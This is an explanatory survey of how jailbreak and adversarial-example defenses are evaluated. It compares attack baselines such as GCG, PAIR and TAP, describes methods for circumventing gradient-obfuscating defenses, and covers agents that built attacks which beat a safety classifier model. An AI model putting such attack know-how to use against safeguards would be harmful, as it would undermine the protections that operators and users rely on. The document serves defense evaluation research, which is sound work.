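Papers from 2026 still use largely the same attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used eight, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. AutoDAN, also from 2023, evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), a study of how refusal works inside a model, used the same three attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tested its defense on ten attacks, including these three and TAP. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applied GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR to a different problem, making models hallucinate.

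Some papers leave GCG out. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) compared its new attack with PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, a later, related attack that builds up a library of strategies. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) used PAIR, AutoDAN-Turbo and a prompt-mutating tool called GPTFuzz. Both papers are about attacks in which one model writes prompts for another, so PAIR is the natural comparison. These papers show that the 2023 methods are still in ordinary use, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't show what share of the field uses each attack.

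GCG and TAP are still used as baselines, but they are no longer especially strong. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) ran 19 attacks on six models, with the same number of queries for every attack of a given type. When they tried text that GCG had found on an open model against newer closed models, it succeeded on 15% of requests on GPT-4o, compared with 7% for repeating the plain request. On Claude Sonnet 4 it succeeded on 2%, compared with 5% for the plain request. An attack that hides the request inside another task reached 98% and 60% on the same two models, with about twice as many queries. TAP had the lowest average in its group, though it also had the group's best result on Claude Sonnet 4 (17%). Luo and Han picked five attacks to represent the rest, and neither GCG nor TAP was among them.

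*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in tests of 20 models with a toolkit of 37 attacks. Fixed templates sent in a single message are becoming less effective, while some attacks that spread over several turns or coordinate several models succeed more than 90% of the time, even on advanced models.

It is unclear whether PAIR or GCG is the stronger of the old baselines, because their ranking depends on the judge. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, PAIR had an average success rate of 91% and GCG 66% under a judge that only looks for refusal phrases. Under a stricter judge, which also checks whether the answer is specific and convincing, PAIR had 21% and GCG 27%. Two of the three target models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, date from 2023, so old targets are still in use along with old attacks.

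### Rebuilding thirty attacks

A baseline is only useful if other people can reproduce it. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Jailbreak Foundry* by having AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks. One agent turned each attack's paper into a plan, another wrote the code, and a third checked the code against the plan. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average. The agents could consult the original code for 22 of the attacks and had only the paper for the other eight.

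The rebuilt attacks had success rates that were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual gaps ran from −16 to +20 points and mostly canceled out; ignoring their direction, the typical gap was 5.7 points. PAIR came out 2 points higher than published and TAP 8 points lower. (GCG was not included, because the project left out white-box attacks.)

The average is biased slightly upward because Fang and colleagues gave an attack a second round of repairs if it fell more than 10 points short of the published figure, but not if it overshot. Six attacks got a second round, which cut their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without those repairs, the overall mean difference would have been a point or two below zero, which is still very close to the published results.

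Published attack results therefore seem to hold up well when someone else repeats them, unlike defense results. This is partly because an attack paper reports that certain prompts worked on a certain model, which a second run can confirm, whereas a defense paper makes a claim about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

But an attack's success rate on one model does little to predict its success rate on another. When Fang and colleagues ran all 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models with one judge, success rates on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%. TAP, which had reached 86% on GPT-4o in the rebuilding test, was among the attacks that scored 0%. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average success rate, 9%, yet one attack broke it 82% of the time. Another attack never worked on GPT-OSS-120B but always worked on Qwen3-14B. Testing GPT-5.1 with TAP alone would have made the model look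 safe, so Fang and colleagues recommend using a small but varied set of attacks rather than any single one.

### Whether GCG is a reference attack

GCG is a reference attack because researchers routinely run it as a minimum test. But surviving GCG is weaker evidence that a defense works than surviving PGD.

PGD's accuracy estimate was nearly right for the image network that Mądry and colleagues released, since much more elaborate attacks lowered it by only three points. GCG was much further off on Llama-2, where it succeeded on 3% of the requests in JailbreakBench while another attack succeeded on 90%. PGD has also been that far off, but on a defense that happened to defeat its usual loss function, whereas Llama-2 had no special protection against GCG beyond its safety training.

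PGD also works within a fixed limit on the size of the change, which makes results from different papers roughly comparable, but jailbreaks have no such limit. For the same 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the PAIR paper reports a GCG success rate of 2%, HarmBench reports 31.8%, and Nguyen and colleagues report 4%, 18% or 34% depending on the judge. Image attacks also suffer from bad implementations and settings, but researchers can trace those problems to the code. Jailbreak evaluations differ in their requests, judges and number of tries, and there is no standard for which choices are right.

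The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD also resisted other gradient attacks. Mazeika and colleagues similarly trained a language model on GCG, which then succeeded against it only 5.9% of the time. The model also became more resistant to PAIR and TAP, but by less, because those attacks search differently. GCG is a much better proxy for other token searches than for jailbreaks in general.

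Many papers reuse text that GCG found on another model instead of running the full attack, as Luo and Han did for their closed targets. Such a static attack set tests whether old text still works, not whether a new search would succeed.

Among people who design white-box token searches, though, GCG does have PGD's role. Their attacks share its objective and build on its code, and *Claudini* (2026) counts more than 30 descendants. In that study, AI agents given over 30 earlier methods produced stronger ones, mostly by recombining old parts. *Claudini* also found that tuning alone made the existing methods considerably better, and it warns against comparing new attacks with untuned defaults. If a new attack beats GCG at its default settings, much of the lead may come from tuning.

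## What an adaptive attack is and why ordinary tests miss it

Researchers tune an attack on the models they have at the time, so a standard attack with its default settings may be badly matched to a new defense. Carlini and colleagues warn in their 2019 guide that even state-of-the-art attacks then have a good chance of working poorly or failing altogether. Adaptive attacks are the usual remedy, but researchers have used the word so loosely that they have called some very weak tests adaptive.

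### What makes an attack adaptive

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adaptive attack as one that is constructed after a defense has been completely specified, takes advantage of knowing how the defense works, and is limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defense, the attack no longer counts as adaptive until it is adapted to the new version.

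An adaptive attack can be weak under this definition. *RATION* (2026) describes a defense that controls what AI agents may do, and one of its tests used a fixed attack written with knowledge of that defense. This attack succeeded less often than the static attacks that came with the benchmark, possibly because the benchmark's makers had already refined theirs over many rounds against a different agent. That refinement seems to have helped more than knowing the defense.

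An attack can also be strong without being adaptive. In *Claudini*, AI agents developed a token search on unrelated models, using random strings as targets. The search then succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, while the best earlier automated method succeeded 82% of the time. The search used this model's gradients, but the agents had not designed the algorithm for it.

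An adaptive attack also doesn't have to be new. Athalye and colleagues examined a defense that switches off randomly chosen neurons each time the network runs. They attacked it with ordinary gradient steps, but combined ten gradients for each step and fixed a numerical error caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. Accuracy fell to 0%. Both changes are trivial, but an attacker has to know the defense to see that the attack needs them.

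Running an old attack for longer is a different kind of improvement. The 2019 guide recommends doubling the number of steps to check whether the attack finds more adversarial examples. White-box attacks on standard photo sets usually stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps, though researchers have occasionally needed a million. But extra steps help only if the gradient points in a useful direction, and if the gradient is zero, the attack makes no progress however long it runs.

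### Why the attacker is assumed to know the defense

The reason is Kerckhoffs' principle, which the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. It holds that a cipher's secrecy should depend only on the key, because an army can replace a stolen key quickly but can't easily replace a cipher that all its officers use.

Carlini and colleagues turn this into two requirements for any secret in a machine-learning defense. The defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract it. Fresh random numbers meet both. The design of the defense fails the first, because if it leaks, the designer has to invent a new one. Model weights are also hard to replace, because the model has to be retrained.

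Designers sometimes accept the principle but overestimate how much protection the remaining secrets provide. One set of image defenses used random numbers at test time, and its designers attributed its robustness to the attacker not knowing them. Athalye and colleagues broke the defenses by assuming the attacker knew only the distribution of those numbers, not their values.

### Three ways to hide a gradient

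At least in the late 2010s, standard image attacks failed on weak defenses most often because the defense had spoiled the gradient. Changes to the image that would fool the model still existed, but the attack could no longer find them by following the slope of the loss. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients when it results from the defense's design, whether or not the designers intended it. Seven of the nine defenses they studied had this problem, in one of three forms.

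**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because some step of the defense has no useful slope. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Values of 0.62 and 0.63 both become 0.6, so the slope of the rounding step is zero. The gradient of a network is the product of the slopes of its successive steps, so a single zero makes the whole gradient zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. But the pixel is still vulnerable. With ε at 8/255, an attacker can raise 0.62 to 0.651, which rounds to 0.7, so the rounding triples the effect of the change.

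The general repair is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defense to get the model's answer, but substitutes a smooth approximation for the troublesome step when it calculates the gradient. If *g* is the preprocessing step, *f* the classifier, and *g*(*x*) is close to *x*, the attacker can simply pretend that *g* does nothing:

∇*f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇*f* evaluated at *g*(*x*)

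The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack may need more steps, but over many steps the errors matter little. The attack still has to use the real defense in the forward calculation. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation there too, the attack became many times less effective on one defense and useless on another, presumably because it was now optimizing against a different model.

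Thermometer encoding is a defense that turns each color value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-step scale becomes 1111110000. Its designers built a special attack for these rows, which left accuracy at 50% on CIFAR-10. BPDA, which here replaced each jump from zero to one with a gradual ramp, lowered it to 0%. The designers also reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. BPDA lowered that to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because the model had been trained against an attack that couldn't search properly.

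**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that use randomness. One defense enlarges each photograph by a random amount and pads it with a random border, which gives 12,528 possible combinations. A standard attack calculates its gradient for one combination, but the defense then draws another, so each gradient is out of date by the time the attack uses it.

The repair, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), is to attack the average. For a random transformation *t*, the attacker draws *n* examples and uses the mean of their gradients:

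∇E[*f*(*t*(*x*))] ≈ (1/*n*) Σ ∇*f*(*tᵢ*(*x*))

The random error in this mean shrinks with the square root of *n*, so 25 samples cut it to a fifth. The attack therefore needs only a reasonable sample of the transformations rather than all of them. The designers of the padding defense had tested an attack on a small fixed set of patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a broader one as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

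**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defense runs a long loop of calculations before classifying the input. The gradient is again a product of slopes, but now with many factors. If a thousand steps each have a slope of 0.9, the product is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which a 32-bit number rounds to zero. If each slope is 1.1, the product is about 10⁴¹, which is too large for a 32-bit number to hold.

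Here the attacker can sometimes avoid the loop by searching over different variables, a technique called reparameterization. Defense-GAN, for example, uses a network that generates handwritten digits from short lists of numbers. Given an image, it searches for the list *z* whose digit *G*(*z*) looks most like that image, then classifies *G*(*z*) instead. The attacker can search over *z* directly for a generated digit that looks like the original but gets the wrong label. In principle the defense should leave such a digit unchanged, because the generator can already produce it.

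Athalye and colleagues found such digits, so a perfect version of Defense-GAN would have had 0% accuracy. But the real version reconstructs digits imperfectly, and its errors often undid the attack. The researchers then switched to BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of images. BPDA worked much better on PixelDefend, which Uesato and colleagues also broke. PixelDefend tries to "purify" images with a generative model, and its accuracy fell to 9% when the attack ignored that step in calculating the gradient. The repairs are general methods, but someone still has to work out which one fits a given defense.

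### Score the worst case for each image

A designer who has run several good attacks can still report the wrong number. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly before any attack, and three attacks each fool it on a different three:

| Attack | Images that fool the model | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 70% |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 70% |
| Best attack for each image | 1 to 9 | 10% |

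Reporting the most damaging single attack gives a robust accuracy of 70%. But an attacker with a copy of the model can run all three on every image and keep whatever works, which leaves only the tenth image. If *s*(*a*, *x*) is 1 when the model survives attack *a* on image *x* and 0 when it doesn't, the two scores are:

- worst single attack: min over *a* of the average over *x* of *s*(*a*, *x*) = 0.7
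- worst case per image: average over *x* of the min over *a* of *s*(*a*, *x*) = 0.1

The second score can never be higher than the first, and it is the right one for a claim about the worst case. The example is extreme, and Carlini and colleagues say that the two scores are often very close in practice. This makes sense if one strong attack fools the model on nearly every image that the weaker ones do. They still recommend scoring per image, partly because it avoids cases where one defense does better against attack X, another does better against attack Y, and it is unclear which is more robust.

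### Warning signs and the Sabre case

Some results can't occur if an attack is searching properly. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of obfuscated gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
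- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

RobustBench bases a warning on a similar sign, when the black-box Square Attack succeeds where white-box attacks have failed. The original results for thermometer encoding contained the same kind of evidence. Adversarial examples made for another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

Alec Diallo and Paul Patras missed an even plainer sign of a faulty attack when they tested Sabre, their defense that filters and reconstructs images before classification. Sabre appeared in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), one of the top conferences in computer security. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini ran the designers' code on CIFAR-10. The model had 92% accuracy on ordinary images. When he turned on the designers' attack, accuracy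 rose to 100% on the subset he was using. He then reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character, and accuracy fell to 5%.

This demonstration shows that the designers' attack didn't test robustness, since it was improving the model's answers. The drop from 92% to 5% doesn't measure how far Sabre fell short of its robustness claim, because the 92% is ordinary accuracy.

The published paper contained the same kind of evidence. It reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack, as Carlini (2024) points out in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. The defense paper also claimed over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker could change every pixel by 0.5, but that is enough to turn any image solid gray, so the true figure can't exceed 10%.

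Diallo and Patras replied that accuracy rose under attack because Sabre removes noise from its inputs. Carlini answered that leaving the images unchanged would then be a stronger attack than the one they had used. His answer seems decisive, because an attack that is less effective than no attack can't support a claim of robustness, whatever the reason for the rise.

Carlini's *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traces the problem to a bug in the evaluation code, which wrongly applied BPDA to Sabre's preprocessing. Carlini fixed the bug by editing one line, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

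The designers said their first code release had been incomplete, and issued a version with a component that the paper hadn't described. They said the component wasn't fundamental to the method and the conference's page limit had left no room for it. Carlini objected that if Sabre needed the component to be secure, the paper should have described it. The new version also had the opposite bug. It added a rounding step, but this time the evaluation left out BPDA where the attack needed it, and changing one line broke the defense again.

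Diallo and Patras then said this version needed another fix to work on CIFAR-10. In late May 2024 they sent new code with about 300 lines of changes, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line. Most of this history comes from Carlini, who was a party to the dispute, but his attacks are easy to check because they are tiny edits to the designers' own code.

The edits required someone to read the code, find the step that was blocking the gradient, and choose the right way around it, but they didn't require a new attack method. BPDA was wrong for one version and necessary for the next, so even a designer who knows the standard repairs can get a meaningless result by applying them without checking.

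### Why passing a checklist proves little

Sabre's results were a clear warning, but the absence of warnings doesn't show that an evaluation is sound. Athalye and colleagues said their five signs might not catch every case, yet other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was truly robust.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) refute this with a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric Noise Injection adds random noise inside a network and learns during training how much to add. Its designers had checked for all five signs and found none. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained image classifiers with and without the noise, then attacked them with PGD.

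In one comparison by Popovic and colleagues, adding noise to a classifier appeared to raise its accuracy against ordinary PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. But when they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without noise. They made 16 such comparisons, across two network designs, two limits on the attacker and several ways of adding noise. In all 16, the noise appeared to help against ordinary PGD but hurt once the attack used averaged gradients.

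The checklist probably missed this because the noise weakened the search without stopping it. PGD still did better than a single step and did more damage when it could make larger changes, so its results looked normal even though they were several points too favorable to the defense.

One counterexample rules out using the checklist as proof, though it can't show how often the checklist misleads people. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged-gradient attack to the list, but say that even this may not catch everything. Carlini and colleagues give a similar warning about the much longer checklist in the 2019 guide, calling its items "neither necessary nor sufficient." They expect that some completely ineffective defenses would satisfy every item. Some of the strongest defenses, including the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, fail at least one item.

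### Can anyone automate an adaptive attack?

No checklist is enough for adapting an attack to a defense, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) state in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" either. They had broken 13 recent defenses, nearly all of which came with an adaptive evaluation by their designers. Such evaluations were almost unknown in 2017 and routine by 2020, but designers were still missing the weaknesses in their own defenses.

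A common mistake was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defense without asking what the new defense required. Designers also tended to test complicated defenses with complicated attacks. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler, and Tramèr and colleagues built them entirely from known techniques. They conclude that the field had the tools it needed but lacked a good method for using them.

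The hardest part to automate is choosing what the attack should maximize. Some defenses include a detector that rejects suspicious images, so the attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector. Suppose an attack scores each goal separately, with a positive score meaning success, and maximizes the sum. The sum ranks an image that scores +10 and −1 above one that scores +1 and +1, although only the second achieves both goals. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent. Even a perfect search would return the wrong image, so repairing the gradient doesn't help. For many detectors, they instead picked an ordinary image of another class and searched for a small change to the original image that would make its internal representation in the network match that of the other image.

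AutoAttack, which appeared in the same year, broke many defenses without any adjustment, but most of them used adversarial training, which leaves the model's way of classifying an image unchanged and so gives an attacker little to adapt to. AutoAttack did less well on k-winners-take-all, a defense that keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero, so that small changes to the image make the output jump. It left the model with 19% accuracy, while a tailored attack reduced accuracy to zero. A fixed attack is also easy to defeat on purpose. A designer can start with a weak defense that happens to resist the parts of AutoAttack that don't use gradients, then add a rounding step to block the gradients that the other parts need.

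An AI agent that reads the defense's code and writes an attack for it is a more serious challenge to the claim. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 51 defenses as researchers had released them and 24 rewritten as exercises for students. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its original level. The best agent on the exercises broke 18 of the 24, but the best on the researchers' code broke only 11 of the 51.

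Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. The agent that did best on real code got 31 of the 51 defenses running in a usable form and calculated gradients for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of a software library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Human experts have the same trouble. According to the 2019 guide, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as attacking them.

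Other failures are more relevant to Tramèr and colleagues' claim. When a defense obfuscated its gradients but still let the attack take steps, the best agent on real code never found the repair. In one case, an agent replaced a missing gradient with one that just added up the pixel values, which is useless for an attack. But these results are from models of 2024 and early 2025, and coding agents have since improved so much that the low success rate is a poor guide to what they can do now.

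*Claudini*, a more recent paper, argues that the minimum standard for testing a defense should be automated research, in which agents develop attacks against it. Its agents adapted their methods to GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that judges whether messages are safe. After 100 rounds of proposing and testing attack algorithms, their best one succeeded on 80% of new requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method. The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. In a separate test on random targets, an agent with the full library of known attacks reached a loss of 0.12, while the same agent starting from GCG alone, with internet access, only got down to 2.12.

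These agents also had an easier task than the one Tramèr and colleagues describe, because the researchers had already chosen the loss. The agents only had to find a better way to minimize it, not recognize when a defense made it the wrong loss to minimize. The 2020 claim still looks right about fixed programs such as AutoAttack, but it was probably too strong as a claim about anything a computer could do. An agent that could reliably choose the right objective for an unfamiliar defense would refute that broader claim.

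## How many image defenses were later broken

Between 2017 and 2022, five teams each attacked a batch of published defenses. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors, which reject suspicious images. Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 more in 2020. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine defenses that run extra calculations on each new image to clean it up or adjust the model.

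That year, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues did the same for graph neural networks in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* These models classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations, and an attacker fools them by adding or removing links.

| Study | Basis for choosing | Examined | Outcome | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | The first seven papers to propose detectors | 10 | Attacks evaded all 10 | 5 added no robustness, 3 added a little, 2 helped only on simple images |
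| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | ICLR 2018 defenses claiming white-box robustness without a proof | 9 | 6 fell completely, 1 partly, 2 held | The 6 ended at 0% to 9% accuracy, the other at 55% |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Papers from three top conferences, one for each idea | 13 | All 13 fell | Most ended no better than a baseline model |
| Croce and colleagues, 2022 | A varied set of recent defenses that adapt to each image | 9 | All 9 had overstated results | 5 to 52 percentage points |
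| Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2022 | Usually the most cited defense in each category, from 49 surveyed | 7 | All 7 had overstated results, though 2 kept some gains | About 40% on a summary score |

The claims held for only two of these 48 defenses. If we exclude the seven graph defenses and the one for speech recognition, 38 of the 40 image defenses failed. That total combines very different kinds of failure.

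### What the failures had in common, and what they didn't

Whether a detector counts as broken depends largely on what its designers claimed. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial digits from an attacker who didn't know it was there. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger than the unprotected network required. That result wouldn't refute designers who claimed robustness only against attackers unaware of the detector. But six of the ten detectors did much worse than believed even against unaware attackers, so those six count as broken whatever their designers claimed.

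The ICLR figure depends on which papers are counted. Athalye and colleagues left out two defenses with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the remaining nine failed, or 78%, and including the three omitted papers lowers the share to 58%. It is also doubtful whether one of the seven should count, because its designers said they hadn't intended it as a defense, although they had attacked it themselves and argued that it was hard to evade.

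The two defenses that held were the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues and a related method called cascade adversarial training. Cascade training held largely because its designers had tested it with a strong attack and reported a low accuracy, 16% with ε at 0.015. Athalye and colleagues got 15%. Ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% at the same ε, so cascade training is a poor choice even though it wasn't broken.

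A defense whose robust accuracy drops only slightly on retest can still make the model weaker. In their 2022 study of test-time defenses, Croce and colleagues measured each model with and without its added defense. The four defenses with the smallest drops, about 5 to 9 points, all left the model weaker than it was without them. In one case the designers reported 52.7% robust accuracy, the retest found 43.8%, and the underlying model scored 49.3% by itself. The robustness came from the underlying model, and the added defense reduced it while making each classification 40 times slower.

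The most helpful defense raised robust accuracy from 0% for the underlying model to 33.7%. A simple tally would still list it among the worst failures, because its reported robust accuracy was 69.7%. It also made classification 176 times slower, and 33.7% is well below what good adversarially trained models achieve.

It therefore makes sense to measure how much of the claimed gain survived, as well as how far accuracy fell. One of the 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues examined blends each image with others before classifying it. Its designers reported about 57% accuracy under their own adaptive attack, and the new attack lowered that to 43.9%. The same network scored 42.5% without the blending, so the claimed gain of about 15 points had shrunk to 1.4. Other defenses in the batch lost nearly all or all of their accuracy. An ensemble based on error-correcting codes fell from a reported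 57% to under 5%, and another ensemble fell from 48% to zero.

The graph result is harder to compare with the rest. The 40% is a relative fall in a score that summarizes accuracy over many sizes of attack, not a fall of 40 percentage points. Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested every defense against changes made both before and after training, although some designers had evaluated only one of these. But they helped the defenses by first tuning their settings for robustness. Almost half still did worse than an ordinary undefended graph network when the attacker targeted the whole test set.

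### Two percent or nearly all

The 40 defenses are a small, non-random sample of the literature, so we can't conclude from them that about 95% of image defenses don't work.

The best estimate of the size of that literature comes from AutoAdvExBench, the benchmark for AI agents. To build it, Carlini and colleagues started with almost all of the 612,495 papers uploaded to a large preprint server over ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and a language model then picked out 1,652 that might propose a defense. From these the team selected 211 that definitely did, had public code and differed meaningfully from one another. They spent a few hours trying to run the code for each and reproduced 46.

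The same paper reports that "over thirty" published defenses are known to be ineffective. Its sources for that figure don't include the seven from ICLR 2018, so the total is probably closer to 40, or 2.4% of 1,652.

Both percentages are correct, but neither is an estimate of how many defenses work. Let *N* be the number of candidate papers, *b* the number known to be broken, *u* the number that nobody has examined closely, and *q* the unknown share of those that would fail if someone did. Then:

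share broken = (*b* + *q* × *u*) / *N*

Of the 1,652 defenses (*N*), 40 were broken (*b*) and about 1,610 were unexamined (*u*). The broken share is therefore 2.4% if every unexamined defense is sound and 99.9% if none is. We can infer almost nothing about the overall share from the five studies unless the defenses they examined resemble the ones they didn't.

Some evidence suggests that *q* is lower than 95%, at least if a failure means a large drop. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 58 models in 2020, 20 lost more than 10 points. Using that share for *q* gives an overall figure of about 35%. AutoAttack isn't adapted to each defense, so it will have missed some failures.

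The count of 1,652 papers is uncertain. Carlini and colleagues set the filter to let through doubtful cases so that it wouldn't miss real defenses, which means some of the papers will be about something else. If half of them were, the known failures would be about 5% of the defenses. Including defenses that never appeared on the preprint server would lower that percentage.

### Why the examined defenses aren't typical

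Some of the selection makes the field look worse than it is, because the studies tended to leave out the types of defense most likely to hold. Athalye and colleagues excluded defenses with proofs. Mujkanovic and colleagues excluded a category of ten papers on robust training, noting that Tramèr and colleagues had done something similar. For images, adversarial training has the best record.

Choosing one defense for each idea also gives adversarial training much less weight than a count of papers would. Carlini and colleagues mention dozens of variants of adversarial training that differ in how they train the model but make no difference to someone attacking it. They included only one or a few in their benchmark, which is sensible when the aim is to cover different ideas.

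Attackers may also pick defenses that look breakable. Sabre's published results, for instance, included an accuracy that no classifier could achieve, which is a good reason to look closer. And a single break doesn't usually count as a research contribution, so published attacks tend to cover a batch of defenses that share some new weakness. An attacker who spends a month failing to break one defense probably has even less to publish. (Athalye and colleagues did report their two failures, so this bias isn't universal.)

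Other kinds of selection make the field look better than it is. Most of the examined defenses had passed peer review, often at the most competitive conferences, and their code was usually available. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, estimates that each of the three main machine-learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defense papers at the time. That is 150 to 300 submissions in one round, though some were surely resubmissions. He adds that many defenses posted online have obvious flaws and are never accepted anywhere. If reviewers filter out weak papers even slightly better than chance, the unexamined defenses should be worse on average than the examined ones.

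Carlini and colleagues couldn't get 165 defenses running. Most depended on outdated software or lacked instructions, and the team is careful not to call the papers wrong. But nobody can easily break a defense that won't run, so these defenses count as unbroken by default.

It isn't obvious which set of biases is larger. Those that make the failure rate look too low seem strong for unusual new designs, where the defenses that failed had already passed review. For the many variants of adversarial training, the biases that make the rate look too high probably matter more. A single failure rate for "image defenses" hides this difference, so separate rates for the two groups would be more useful.

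### What a random audit would need

Tramèr and colleagues and Mujkanovic and colleagues both chose which defenses to test before seeing any results, and reported every defense they had chosen. This rules out picking the easily broken ones afterward. Their samples still weren't random, because they selected for variety and prominence.

For a random audit, auditors would start with a verified list of real defenses and record the claims made for each one, including the limits on the attacker and the robust accuracy. They would then pick defenses at random, preferably within separate groups such as adversarial training, detectors and image cleaning. Before attacking any of them, the auditors would decide how large a drop in accuracy counts as a break and how to treat a defense whose accuracy comes mostly from the underlying model. Experts would put at least a minimum amount of effort into attacking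 each defense, and those that survived would count only as unbroken so far.

The sample wouldn't have to be very large. For a margin of error of 10 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence, the standard formula gives:

*n* ≈ 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.10)² ≈ 96

The hard part is getting 96 defenses to run. If only 46 in 211 work, as in AutoAdvExBench, auditors could test about 21 of the 96 straight away. If 19 of those failed, the failure rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 20%, if the other 75 are all sound, to 98%, if none are. Excluding those 75 would give a precise answer, but only for defenses with well-maintained code.

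So the auditors would have to rebuild most of the sample, which is slow. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed half an hour for a first working attack on one graph defense and three days for another. At three days each, attacking 96 defenses would take 288 days. If rebuilding took, say, five times as long as attacking, doing both would take around 1,700 working days, or about seven years for one person. This is a rough upper guess, since many defenses would take less than three days to attack, but it helps explain why researchers have settled for batches of about ten.

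### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent that could rebuild and attack defenses on its own would change this calculation. In early 2025, Carlini and colleagues ran attacks that cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. At those rates, attacking 96 defenses would have cost less than $400.

The agents weren't good enough in March 2025, when the best one broke 21% of the real implementations. By July, when Carlini and colleagues published the conference version of the paper, Claude Opus 4 had reached 30% and the strongest ensemble of agents 37%. The ensemble broke 87% of the student exercises.

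Success on the tidy exercise versions did not reliably predict success against the real defenses. Opus 4 scored only slightly higher than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises (79% against 75%), but it broke more than twice as many of the real defenses (30% against 13%).

These scores are now well over a year old, and one new model had already raised them by 9 points in four months. In 2026 the agents in *Claudini* outperformed existing attack methods, but they were attacking language models, which doesn't require reviving old image code.

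The 37% figure does not measure the share of image defenses that are broken. Many of the agents' failures were programming failures, which don't show whether the defense works. The benchmark also counts any attack that more than halves the original accuracy as a success, even if the defense performs as its designers claimed. For example, if a defense has 90% ordinary accuracy and its designers correctly claim 40% under attack, an agent that reduces accuracy to 40% scores a success. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating a success as a definitive break, since they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defenses.

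There is also a risk in the other direction, because other researchers had already published attacks on some of these defenses and the models may have been trained on them. This doesn't seem to have helped much. When the team gave an agent the relevant attack paper, its success rate didn't significantly improve. Stronger models might make better use of such papers, so a future audit should include defenses that nobody has publicly attacked.

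### What happened after the breaks

Tramèr and colleagues contacted all 13 teams whose defenses they had attacked before publishing and offered to share code or adversarial examples. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other never answered.

Sabre's designers responded by changing the defense, and Carlini broke each version. According to Carlini, he emailed the designers six times over six weeks about their second fix, then asked the conference's program chairs for help, and learned nothing new from either. The new code arrived only after he had published his complaint. His account mentions no retraction or correction of the paper.

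The conference that accepted Sabre had made a similar mistake in 2023. It accepted a defense whose designers reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when every pixel could change by up to 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 1 is already enough for an attacker to replace the image with any other image.

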